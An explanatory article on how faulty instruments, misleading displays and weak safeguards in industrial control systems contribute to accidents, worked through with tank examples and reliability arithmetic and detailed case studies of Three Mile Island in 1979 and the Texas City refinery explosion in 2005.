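# Control-System and Interface Failures as Causes of Industrial Accidents

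## How industrial plants are measured, controlled and protected

In refineries, chemical works, pipelines and power stations, instruments measure levels, pressures, temperatures and flows. Computers adjust valves and pumps in response, and operators watch the results on control-room screens and step in when something looks wrong. Operators cannot see inside the pipes, so most of what they know about a plant comes from this equipment. If it gives them wrong or missing information, or acts incorrectly, people can die. Official investigators have traced several well-known accidents partly to such failures, from the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 to one involving an oil pipeline in the Gulf of Mexico in 2023. The same few types of device recur in these accidents, and a single storage tank is enough to show what they do.

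### Filling a tank

Suppose a pump is filling a 10-metre-high fuel tank through an inlet valve. The level rises by one metre an hour, and the operators want to stop at 8 metres.

A sensor, also called a transmitter, measures the level and sends the value as an electrical signal. A controller compares that value with the target, or setpoint, and adjusts the inlet valve, opening it while the level is low and closing it as the level nears 8 metres. The valve is the actuator, the device that carries out the controller's command. The sensor, controller and valve together form a control loop. The controller follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance. Guidance on control systems from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a learning system in direct control of a process as novel.

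The hardware varies from site to site. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs control or protection logic. A distributed control system (DCS) is the network of computers and screens that operators use to run a whole plant. Companies use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) for equipment spread over long distances, such as the pumps and valves of a pipeline. In each case, control-room operators work through an operator interface, which is the set of lights, gauges, screens and alarms.

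The operator sees the level climbing on the tank's screen. If it reaches 8.5 metres, a high-level alarm sounds. An alarm only alerts a person, who must then act. Here the operator has an hour and a half to stop the pump before fuel reaches the rim. If nobody does, a separate switch with its own float cuts power to the pump at 9.5 metres. This automatic action is called a trip. An interlock works in a similar way but prevents an operation from starting. For example, it might block any command to restart the pump while the level is above 9.5 metres. According to HSE, an interlock releases once the condition clears, whereas a trip should normally stay tripped until someone resets it.

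In HSE's scheme, ordinary control keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, while protection acts when the plant is heading outside its safe limits. Companies install ordinary control mainly for economic reasons. On a tank, for example, the control loop works whenever the tank is filling, but the protective trip may sit idle for years. Engineers use the term "protection layers" for multiple safeguards that are each meant to stop the accident even if the others fail.

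That only works if the layers are independent. Suppose the trip took its reading from the control loop's sensor, and the sensor stuck at 6 metres. The controller would hold the valve open because 6 is below 8, and the trip would never act because 6 is below 9.5. The same fault would cause the overfilling and disable the protection against it. *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides on reliability by Lundteigen and Rausand, therefore shows a storage tank with two complete chains. One sensor, computer and valve control the filling, while a second sensor and computer and a separate shutdown valve protect against overfilling.

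Alarms often belong partly to the control system and partly to the protection system. A site can save the price of a second sensor by taking the high-level alarm from the one that feeds the controller. If that sensor sticks at 6 metres, the operator's screen keeps showing 6 metres and the alarm doesn't sound when the level rises too high.

### Three ways for a measurement to mislead

The simplest case is a broken sensor. Some faults are easy to detect by design. In a common arrangement, the sensor sends a current of 4 milliamps when the tank is empty and 20 when it is full. A cut wire gives zero, which is outside the valid range, so the electronics can flag a fault. A float jammed halfway up or a blocked connection to the tank is harder to detect, because the sensor keeps sending a believable value.

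A working sensor can also mislead, because it measures a substitute for the quantity that matters. Many level gauges measure pressure near the bottom of the tank and calculate the liquid's height from it. Pressure also depends on the liquid's density, so the calculation uses an assumed density. If a technician sets the gauge for fuel at 800 kilograms per cubic metre and the tank then receives warmer or lighter fuel at 720, the gauge shows 9 metres when the true level is 10. HSE warns of this weakness in gauges that infer level from back pressure, and recommends measuring as directly as possible. It also gives examples from reactors that need stirring and cooling. If a stirrer's blades fall off, the shaft still turns at normal speed, but the torque on it changes. A running pump is weak evidence that cooling water is flowing.

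Finally, the quantity may leave the instrument's range. If the gauge spans only the lowest 9 metres, it may still read 9 when the fuel stands at 9.9, so a rising level looks steady on the screen. HSE asks for sensors that suit the full range of conditions they may meet, including excursions beyond the plant's safe limits where necessary. Designers can easily overlook these excursions because they choose most instruments for the plant's usual conditions.

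A material balance offers a check on all three. It uses the flows in and out to calculate how much the tank should hold, then compares that with the gauge reading. If the tank has a floor area of 500 square metres and 500 cubic metres of fuel arrive in an hour with none drawn off, the level should rise by a metre. If the gauge has not moved, pumping should stop, because either the gauge or the flow meter is wrong or the fuel is going somewhere else.

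### Revealed and hidden failures

Faults tend to show in equipment that is in constant use. If a tank's inlet valve jams, the level goes wrong and somebody notices. But the high-level switch is not needed until the tank overfills, so it can be broken for months without any visible sign.

Some safeguard failures are safe. A switch may fail by stopping the pump for no reason, which costs money and annoys people but leaves the tank safe. Designers try to make failures happen this way, for example by having the switch pass a current whenever all is well, so that a broken wire or a lost power supply stops the pump. Some dangerous failures remain that no self-check detects. Only a real emergency or a proof test (a periodic test of whether a normally idle safeguard still works) will reveal them.

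How likely is the switch to be dead when the tank needs it? Just after a successful test, the chance is close to zero. It then grows with every week that passes. If undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that one has occurred by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. Over a test interval τ the probability climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λτ, so its average is half the final value:

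average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

If the rate is 0.02 a year, or one such failure in fifty years of service, and the switch is tested yearly, the average probability that it will fail when called on is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, or one in a hundred. Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret this number as the fraction of time the safeguard is out of action, here between three and four days a year. Testing every two years instead doubles the figure. The rate has to cover the whole chain, from the float to the device that cuts the power, and HSE notes that actuators are often the least reliable part.

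These failures are so rare that testing can look like wasted effort. For a switch that fails about 0.0175 times a year, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 yearly tests will pass, on average, before one finds a fault. A technician could look after one such switch for a whole career and never see it fail, but a site with 25 of them should expect to find a failed one about every two years.

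The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault and that someone repairs it promptly, and any time the switch spends bypassed must be added to the result. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why real tests fall short. A test would destroy some parts, such as the canisters that smother an explosion with powder. Others cannot be reached while the plant is running, or cannot be tested realistically without exposing workers to pressure or toxic material. Sometimes the test method misses faults. Pressing a test button on the tank's switch checks the wiring and the pump's circuit breaker, but does not detect a float that has corroded onto its rod.

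A small gap in the yearly test can nearly double a switch's average probability of failing on demand. Suppose the test catches nine-tenths of the possible faults, and the rest stay hidden for the ten years until someone replaces the switch. The faults the test catches contribute 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.009, and those it misses contribute 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.01. The total is about 0.019, compared with a documented figure of 0.01 that assumes the test catches every fault.

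### Why two safeguards may be little better than one

One remedy is to fit a second switch, so that either can stop the pump. If each switch fails once in 100 demands, both should fail together once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), but only if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely.

Even the testing schedule affects this slightly. If a technician tests both switches on the same day, both are least reliable in the same weeks before the next test, and the correct average is (λτ)² / 3, or about 0.00013. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend staggering the tests. Spacing them six months apart lowers the average for the tank to about 0.00008.

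Common-cause failures, in which a single event or defect disables several safeguards at once, do far more damage. Examples include a bad batch from one manufacturer, a power cut, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both switches. Engineers usually estimate their effect by assuming that some fraction of all failures, called the beta factor, hits both devices together. Against those failures, two devices protect no better than one, so their failure probabilities can't be multiplied. For the two switches on the tank, tested together, the results are as follows.

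| Share of failures that hit both switches | Average probability that both are dead on demand |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00013 |
| 1% | 0.00023 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| All | 0.01 |

If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the pair is about eight times as likely to fail as a calculation assuming independent failures suggests, and adding more identical switches would hardly help. In a similar exercise with three sensors, of which two must work, Lundteigen and Rausand attribute about 87% of the remaining risk to common causes. Making the switches differ helps more. HSE suggests using different technologies and separate cable routes, power supplies, and maintenance and test procedures. Each of these measures costs money without changing how the plant runs on a normal day.

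The same arithmetic applies to layers of different kinds. HSE does not let a company claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or roughly one in eleven years. It typically assumes that an operator who must respond to an alarm fails one time in ten, and one in a hundred at best. Suppose the tank's control loop fails once in eleven years, always through its level sensor, and every such failure would overfill the tank. With an independent alarm and an independent trip that fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in 11,000 years. If the alarm instead relies on the failed sensor, which looks almost the same on the engineering drawings, the operator gets no warning and the tank overflows about once in 1,100 years.

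### Who investigates, and what a finding of cause means

Three public bodies wrote many of the investigation reports on such accidents in the United States and Britain, and they do not all have the same job. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, looks for the cause or probable cause of chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial property damage. It cannot fine anyone, and it says it does not assign blame or apportion responsibility. It works mainly by issuing safety recommendations, more than 1,000 since it began work in 1998. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* notes that the President's budget proposes to eliminate the agency's funding.

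The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates pipeline accidents. Under its rules (NTSB, 2022), an investigation determines "one or more probable causes" and does not try to establish anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Other agencies may help gather facts but may not take part in deciding the cause.

HSE both investigates and enforces. Under its *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015), investigations aim to find the immediate and underlying causes and to identify breaches of the law, which can lead to formal notices and prosecution. The United States divides that work between agencies. After an explosion killed two workers at U.S. Steel's Clairton coke works in August 2025, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a regulator, fined the company $118,214. *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* (Raby, 2026) describes the safety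 board's final report, which came separately a year later and included findings about an unwritten cleaning practice and a brittle cast-iron valve more than 70 years old.

These reports use the word "cause" in several senses. HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook for employers, separates the immediate cause, which is the most obvious reason for the event, from underlying causes in how people organised the work and root causes, which are generally failures of management or planning. If a tank overflowed because of a stuck sensor, the sensor would be an immediate cause, the failure to carry out a proof test an underlying cause, and a maintenance budget that did not cover testing perhaps the root cause. CSB uses a looser test, under which a root cause can be any factor without which the accident would not have happened, so several factors can qualify at once. Listing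 an instrument among the causes therefore does not clear a company that neglected it, or show how much the instrument contributed to the accident.

Investigators also usually look beyond the person in the control room. According to HSE's workbook, it is "rarely acceptable" for an investigation to find that operator error was the sole cause. If the tank's operator had missed the high-level alarm, an investigator would ask how many other alarms were sounding at the time and whether there were written instructions for responding to that one.

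## Three Mile Island, 1979: a valve light that showed the command, not the valve

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 started a long argument about how much instruments cause operators' mistakes. A relief valve on the cooling system of the plant's second reactor, TMI-2, stuck open, and the reactor lost water through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The operators thought the valve had closed and the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Much of the reactor's core then overheated and broke up.

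Little radiation escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, published its report, *The Need for Change*, in 1979. The commission expected a negligible effect on people's health, apart from severe but short-lived mental stress, and put the accident's cost at $1 billion or more.

### The pressurizer and its relief valve

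In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the hot core to two steam generators. There it heats a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. The reactor's own water is at about 600°F (315°C) and stays liquid only because the system holds it at roughly 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The pressurizer is a tall tank that opens into this loop. Water fills the lower part, and steam fills the upper part and acts as a cushion. When the water in the loop warms and expands, some of it rises into the tank and compresses the steam. Heaters in the tank make more steam to raise the pressure, and a water spray condenses steam to lower it. If water fills the whole tank, which operators call "going solid", the cushion is gone, and the pressure becomes hard to control and may damage the system.

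Normally the pressurizer is the only place in the loop where water has a surface, so its level indicates how much water the whole loop contains. No instrument at TMI-2 measured the water level in the reactor vessel.

A pilot-operated relief valve sits on top of the tank. At 2,255 psi, an electrical signal to its solenoid, a magnetic coil, opens the valve, and steam flows down a discharge pipe into a drain tank. At 2,205 psi, the signal stops and the valve should close. If it sticks open, operators can close a second valve in the same line, called the block valve.

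### The morning of 28 March

Shortly after 4:00 a.m., with the plant near full power, the pumps that supplied feedwater to the steam generators tripped. Water that had leaked into compressed-air lines probably caused this by making some valves close. With no feedwater to remove its heat, the reactor's water expanded and the pressure rose. The relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, both as designed, but the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6% of the full-power amount.

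Eight days after the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sent reactor owners a preliminary chronology in a bulletin, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979). The sequence below includes details that emerged later.

| Time after the first pump tripped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | Pressure falls to the point where the relief valve should close, but it stays open |
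| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute |
| 4½ minutes | An operator stops one of these pumps and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| About 6 minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil |
| 8 minutes | Operators discover that closed valves are blocking the backup feedwater, and open them |
| 15 minutes | The drain tank bursts its safety disc and spills water into the reactor building |
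| 74 and 101 minutes | Operators stop the reactor's four circulation pumps, two at a time |
| 1¾ to 2 hours | The core begins to heat up |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close the block valve, and the leak stops |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore full injection, but for only 18 minutes |

In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons (120 cubic metres) of water, over a third of its capacity. Part escaped through the valve, and the operators deliberately drained the rest. By 6:48 a.m. up to two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. It also concluded that the emergency pumps would have prevented the core damage, even with the relief valve open, if the operators had left them running.

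### A light wired to the command

The relief valve had also stuck open about a year before the accident, and the company then installed a red light for it in the control room. The light came on when the control system sent the solenoid a signal to open the valve and went out when the signal stopped, whether or not the valve had closed. TMI-2 had no switch on the valve to show its actual position and no flow meter in the discharge pipe to show whether anything was passing through.

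At 13 seconds the signal stopped and the light went out, although the valve was fully open. The NRC's Special Inquiry Group later commissioned a study of how the control room had affected the operators. In that study, *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) assumed that when the pressurizer level was climbing past its normal limit, at about three and a half minutes, an operator checked the light and ruled out the valve as the cause. The operators went on treating the valve as closed for more than two hours.

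The design went against a US military standard of the time, under which designers should not use an extinguished light to mean "ready" or "complete", and a display should show more than the result of operating a control. A burnt-out bulb looked the same as a closed valve, and the operators had no way to test the bulb.

### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

About a minute into the accident, the pressurizer level began to rise quickly. At first, more water was entering the system than leaving it. Then the steam generators boiled dry because they were getting no feedwater, so the reactor's water warmed and expanded again. The open valve was also at the top of the pressurizer, so water from the rest of the loop moved up towards the leak.

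Then the water in the reactor began to boil. At the pressure where the plant later settled, a little over 1,000 psi, steam takes up about 20 times as much space as the water it came from. The expanding steam pushed liquid water out of the way, some of it up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed a high level there, but it no longer indicated how much water was around the core. The 2005 Texas City refinery accident involved the opposite error, a level reading that fell as a tower overfilled.

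The operators concluded that the system was nearly full. "We were soon going to have a solid system," Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the emergency pumps, later testified. He and his colleagues also began to drain water from the loop. Malone and colleagues calculated that the net flow into the system averaged about 70 gallons a minute until roughly 100 minutes into the accident. The emergency procedure set a minimum of 250 gallons a minute for each injection line.

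The operators' training also encouraged them to reduce the emergency injection of cooling water. The plant's technical specifications prohibited filling the pressurizer to 400 inches, the top of its scale, except for certain tests. The emergency procedure for a leak listed falling pressure and falling level together as the symptoms, so a rising level seemed to rule out a leak. The operators were also used to bypassing the emergency injection after a turbine trip, because pressure had sometimes dipped low enough to start it when nothing was seriously wrong. A member of the company's training staff agreed in testimony that the procedure did not say when it was safe to reduce the flow.

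The operators could have used the pressure and temperature readings to correct the mistake. At about six minutes, the water leaving the reactor was at 584°F and the pressure had dropped to 1,350 psi, almost exactly the pressure at which water of that temperature boils. The control room displayed both numbers, but to see that together they meant boiling, an operator had to look them up on a curve in the written procedures.

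Another sign was that the circulation pumps shook badly because they were pumping steam mixed with water. The operators stopped them because they feared the shaking would wreck the pumps or the pipes, and because a procedure required it in such conditions. They expected the water to keep circulating as hot water rose and cooler water sank, but pockets of steam blocked the flow. The NRC listed stopping the pumps as one of six failures behind the core damage and the release of radiation. The core then heated up, and the temperature of the coolant leaving it rose above 620°F, the top of the instrument's scale.

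### Correct readings that did not help

Steam and water from the relief valve heated the discharge pipe, and the control room had an accurate reading of the pipe's temperature. One procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. He thought the pipe was hot because the valve had opened briefly at the start, and he expected it to take some time to cool. He was also used to high readings, because the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly. The pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks, and no one had closed the block valve. No procedure specified how hot the pipe should get after a normal opening or how fast it should cool.

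The drain tank's pressure and temperature would have been better evidence, but the gauges were on a panel outside the main operating area. They had no chart recorder, so an operator who checked them could see only the current readings. Eleven minutes into the accident, shortly before the tank's disc burst, an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks in the reactor building. An instrument later showed more than six feet of water there. The operators looked for another source. The level in one steam generator had risen without explanation, so they suspected a leak there and shut the generator off at about 87 minutes. Pressure in the building then dropped slightly, which seemed to confirm their theory.

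The fault in the backup feedwater was in principle easier to see, because two lights correctly showed that a valve on each supply line was closed. All three backup pumps had started within the first 14 seconds, and an operator noted that they were running, but he did not notice the lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The panel did not show how much water was reaching the steam generators, so the running pumps appeared to be supplying them. Operator Craig Faust found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them.

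In its bulletin, the NRC wanted all operating and maintenance staff to understand the "extreme seriousness" of having both feedwater lines blocked. Investigators later found that the eight minutes without feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome, though the problem distracted the operators from the leak.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had over 750 alarm lights, which the designers had not grouped by function or ranked by importance, and operators could not silence the trivial ones. Faust later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A computer printed the alarms in order, which might have helped the crew work out what had started the trouble, but the Kemeny Commission found that the printer fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, losing some of the record. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control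 room, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved it. One of the operators had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had done nothing.

The order to close the block valve may have come from someone new to the problem. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested it, but also said the crew did it because they could think of nothing else. Malone and colleagues accept that newcomers identified the problem, and argue that the newcomers could judge the readings afresh because they had not spent the previous weeks working with a leaking valve.

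### The study of the control room

Malone and colleagues reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident to find out how much the control room had contributed to it. They built a full-size model of the panels from 280 photographs, and the four men who had been on duty walked through what they had done. The researchers also checked the panels against US Army design checklists, reviewed the training and procedures, and visited two plants of the same generation, Oconee 3 and Calvert Cliffs 1.

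The displays on the three panel sections covering the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the feedwater side failed 137 of the 150 applicable criteria, or 91%. That figure counts glare on a meter the same as a misleading valve light, so it does not measure how much the panel contributed to the accident. The comparison with the other plants is more useful because it shows what designers could already do in the late 1960s.

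| | TMI-2 | Oconee 3 | Calvert Cliffs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays hidden from a short operator standing at the main console | 503 | 2 | 0 |
| Upright meters above that operator's eye level | 115 | 1 | 75 |
| Different meanings of a red light | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Sampled controls and displays that operators had relabelled | 43% | 34% | 65% |

TMI-2 was much worse than the other two plants on visibility, but not on labelling or colour. Operators at Calvert Cliffs had relabelled more of their panel than those at TMI-2, and all three plants used colours inconsistently.

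The researchers also examined whether the crew was weak. Zewe had scored highest of all TMI operators on the latest requalification examination, and the two control-room operators whose scores were available were both in the upper half. The company's training programme met every government requirement, but only 5% of it was simulator practice, and the crew had never seen a pressurizer without its steam cushion on the simulator.

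The study attributed the errors to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training rather than to deficiencies in the operators. It allowed one possible exception, the closing of the backup feedwater valves, which someone must have done without telling the crew.

### How much did operator error explain?

All the investigators accepted that the operators had made serious mistakes. According to the Kemeny Commission, other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause, because the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. The Commission agreed that it would have been minor, but said this did not explain why trained people had turned the cooling down. It pointed to their poor training, the confusing procedures, the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents, and the control room. The Commission thought these weaknesses made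 an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". The sociologist Charles Perrow later developed this idea into a general theory of accidents.

The disagreement affected what NRC would do next. NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* describes how the agency set up a team of engineers and scientists in May 1979 to identify the safety problems that the accident had exposed. The team's first report, that July, distinguished design errors, which generally require a shutdown and redesign, from human errors, which are usually open to "prompt and specific correction". Malone and colleagues objected that many apparent human errors are caused by design. Retraining the operators at TMI-2 would not have fixed the valve light, which could go out while the valve was open.

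The operators are easier to fault for their response to the discharge pipe's temperature. They had a correct reading and a written instruction to close the block valve at 130°F, which would have stopped the leak. But the plant's management had let that instruction lapse for weeks, so ignoring it was already normal practice.

Malone and colleagues say they fully agree with the Commission, although they go further than it did. The Commission still called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. It regarded the fundamental problems as "people-related", meaning that they involved managers and regulators as well as operators, and it did not exempt individuals. It also thought that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. The industry's own account, the Nuclear Energy Institute's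 *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, attributes the accident to equipment failure combined with the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition.

An earlier incident supports the Commission's view. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, whose reactor, like TMI-2's, was supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. As at TMI-2, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and a different crew interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they trusted the level. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm.

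Three people saw the danger before the accident. Thirteen months before it, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the likelihood of such an error in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. The Kemeny Commission found that neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed any of this on to the companies running the reactors.

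### Changes to instructions and instruments

The quickest remedy was to change the rules for operators. In its April 1979 bulletin, the NRC told owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure operators did not override automatic safety actions or rely on pressurizer level alone. If low pressure had started the emergency injection, operators had to leave it on until either both of the larger low-pressure pumps had been running steadily for 20 minutes, or the injection had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. At TMI-2 the water reached its boiling point within about six minutes, so this rule would have kept the pumps on.

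Some reactors from another supplier, Westinghouse, had the same false assumption built into their protection systems. Their automatic injection started only if pressure and pressurizer level were both low. With a leak like the one at TMI-2, the level would have stayed high and the pumps might not have started. The NRC's *Review of Operational Errors and System Misalignments* told the owners to set the level switches permanently to their "low" state, so that low pressure alone would start the injection.

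New instruments took longer. NRC required plants to fit a direct indication of whether their relief valves were open, and a display of how far the reactor's water was from boiling. NRC's *Task I.D* describes two further requirements: a review of every plant's control-room design, and a safety parameter display console, which shows the most important readings in an emergency in one place. By December 1980 the owner's engineering company had reviewed the neighbouring reactor's control room, and GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) recommended improvements.

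## Texas City, 2005: a level reading that fell while the tower overfilled

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. For about three hours they pumped flammable liquid into it and let almost none out. The liquid eventually reached the top of the 170-foot (52-metre) tower, but the control-room screen showed a level of about 8 feet that was slowly falling. The liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

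The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is the official account. The board conducted 370 interviews, tested the instruments and used the control system's stored data to calculate how much liquid the tower actually held.

### The tower and its start-up

The tower separated raffinate, a petrol-like mixture of hydrocarbons, into a lighter and a heavier product. Pumps fed the raffinate in near the middle. Other pumps drew liquid from the bottom, sent it through a furnace and returned it hot. The heat boiled the lighter part, which rose through a stack of 70 trays while the heavier part ran down. A pipe carried the vapour from the top of the tower down the outside to the condensers. The heavier liquid flowed from the bottom to storage tanks.

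In normal operation, liquid pooled only in about the bottom 6½ feet of the tower. A level transmitter measured the depth of this pool, and in automatic mode a control loop opened the valve in the line to storage whenever the level rose above the setpoint. The transmitter covered only the range from about 4 to 9 feet above the base, so a reading of 50% meant 6½ feet and 100% meant 9 feet.

The written procedure required operators to fill the tower to 50%, put the valve in automatic and then heat the liquid by no more than 50°F (28°C) an hour. But the level swung up and down during start-ups. If it fell too far, the furnace could lose its flow of liquid and overheat its tubes, so operators usually kept the level well above 50% and worked the valve by hand.

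### The morning of 23 March

A night-shift operator began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the screen read 99%. The true level was about 13 feet, 4 feet above the top of the transmitter's range. He had also filled the connected pipes and heat exchangers, but the logbook entry recorded only that he had brought in some raffinate. The day-shift operator at the control board took this to mean that only the tower was full, so he expected its level to drop once the pumps started circulating liquid to the rest of the equipment.

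He also believed he had orders not to send the heavy product to storage, probably because of a muddled conversation about which tanks were full. He closed the outlet valve, and at 9:51 a.m. the crew resumed pumping raffinate in. The one supervisor on shift who knew the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The board operator was also running two other process units and was on his 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts.

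| Time | True level | Level on the screen | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 a.m. | 13 feet | 99% (8.95 feet) | Stopped filling for the night |
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 feet | 93% (8.65 feet) | Lit two more furnace burners |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 feet | 88% (8.4 feet) | Increased the fuel to the furnace |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 feet | 80% (8.0 feet) | Cut the fuel and began to open the outlet valve |
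| 1:04 p.m. | 158 feet | 78% (7.9 feet) | Was draining the tower faster than filling it |
| 1:14 p.m. | Overflowing | | Tried to find the cause of a pressure spike |

Just before 12:42 the pressure in the tower had risen to 33 pounds per square inch (psi), because the liquid was compressing the nitrogen left above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom, which had happened in earlier start-ups, and vented some gas. The board operator, also worried that no heavy product was leaving, opened the outlet valve in steps. Liquid began to flow out at 12:59, and by 1:04 more was leaving than entering.

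This came too late, and at first it made things worse. The outgoing liquid was hot and passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower heated up quickly and expanded. Vapour bubbles had been collapsing in the cooler liquid above them, but now they stopped collapsing and took up space. According to the CSB, boiling less than 0.1% of the liquid was enough to push the liquid at the top into the overhead pipe.

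The relief valves were on that pipe, 148 feet below its highest point. A column of raffinate that tall adds roughly 40 psi at its base. The pressure there jumped from about 21 psi to over 60, and all three valves, set at 40 to 42 psi, opened. In six minutes they released about 51,900 gallons (196,000 litres) into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collected discharges and had a stack open to the air. The drum filled, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack. At 1:20 p.m. the vapour ignited, most likely from an idling diesel pickup.

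All 15 dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. The false level reading helped cause the overflow, but it does not explain why the overflow killed so many people. In the October 2005 statement *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident*, lead investigator Don Holmstrom said a properly designed drum and flare would have contained the liquid and burned off the vapour.

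### How the transmitter turned density into level

The transmitter was a displacer, which *Texas City Refinery explosion* (Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues, 2020) identifies as the torque-tube type. A long, heavy cylinder hangs in the liquid from a metal tube. The liquid supports part of the cylinder's weight, equal to the weight of the liquid the cylinder displaces. The tube twists less as this support grows, and the electronics convert the twist into a level reading.

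The support depends on how much of the cylinder is under the surface and on how dense the liquid is. The instrument cannot tell these apart, so a technician has to set it for an assumed density. The result is:

reading = 100% × (submerged length ÷ full length) × (actual density ÷ assumed density)

While the surface is somewhere along the cylinder, the reading follows the level reasonably well. Once the liquid covers the whole cylinder, the submerged length cannot increase any further, and the first fraction stays at 1:

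reading = 100% × (actual density ÷ assumed density)

From then on the instrument measures the liquid's density. Another 150 feet of liquid above the cylinder doesn't change the reading, but heating the liquid lowers the reading because hot liquid is less dense.

CSB's slides for its public meeting, *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), give the transmitter's setting as a specific gravity of 0.8, or 800 kilograms per cubic metre. Raffinate is lighter than that. The liquid returning from the furnace warmed by about 73°F an hour between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. and reached a peak of 307°F (153°C), so it must have started near 88°F (31°C). For the mixture in CSB's computer model, ordinary density data give roughly 655 kilograms per cubic metre at the lower temperature and 535 at the higher. If the liquid around the cylinder was equally hot, a fully covered transmitter should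 have shown:

- at 10 a.m., 100% × 655 ÷ 800 = 82%
- at 1 p.m., 100% × 535 ÷ 800 = 67%

The reading drops by 15 points even though the cylinder stays submerged. The level shown on the actual display fell from 97% to 79% over the same three hours. Both drops are a little under a fifth of the starting value, so heating is enough to explain the decline.

It does not explain why the readings were so high to begin with. For the transmitter to show 97% at a setting of 0.8, the liquid would have needed a density of 776, higher than that of any hydrocarbon in the modelled mixture. The transmitter must have had some other error too, perhaps in its zero point or its span.

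The wrong setting still mattered. CSB found that nobody had calibrated the transmitter for this liquid at its operating temperature, probably because the instrument's data sheet was out of date. If a technician had set it for the hot liquid, at 535, the formula would have given 122% in the cool liquid and 100% at the hottest point, so the screen would have stayed at the top of its scale all morning. The board operator told investigators he thought the tower was safe as long as the level was within the transmitter's range, so a reading stuck at 100% might have alarmed him. But crews had often run the tower off the top of the scale before, and he might not have been concerned.

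At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer gauge showed a correct level, but that level was a poor guide to the water around the core. At Texas City, the reading itself was wrong. It was equally believable because the board operator expected the level to fall as liquid moved into other equipment and the tower warmed up, and he saw the reading fall.

### The alarms and the sight glass

The tower had two high-level alarms. One used the transmitter's signal and sounded at 3:09 a.m., when the reading passed 72%. It stayed active until the explosion, but the operators learned nothing new from it because they meant to fill the tower past that point. Over the 19 start-ups between April 2000 and the accident, the level rose above this alarm's set point 65 times and stayed there for more than 50 hours in total.

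The other alarm had its own switch, which should have tripped at 7.9 feet. It never sounded, because worn and misaligned parts had jammed the mechanism. The operators did not know its setting, which appeared in neither the procedure nor the training material, so nobody noticed during the night that it should have gone off. The next day the board operator took its silence as a sign that the falling level reading was correct.

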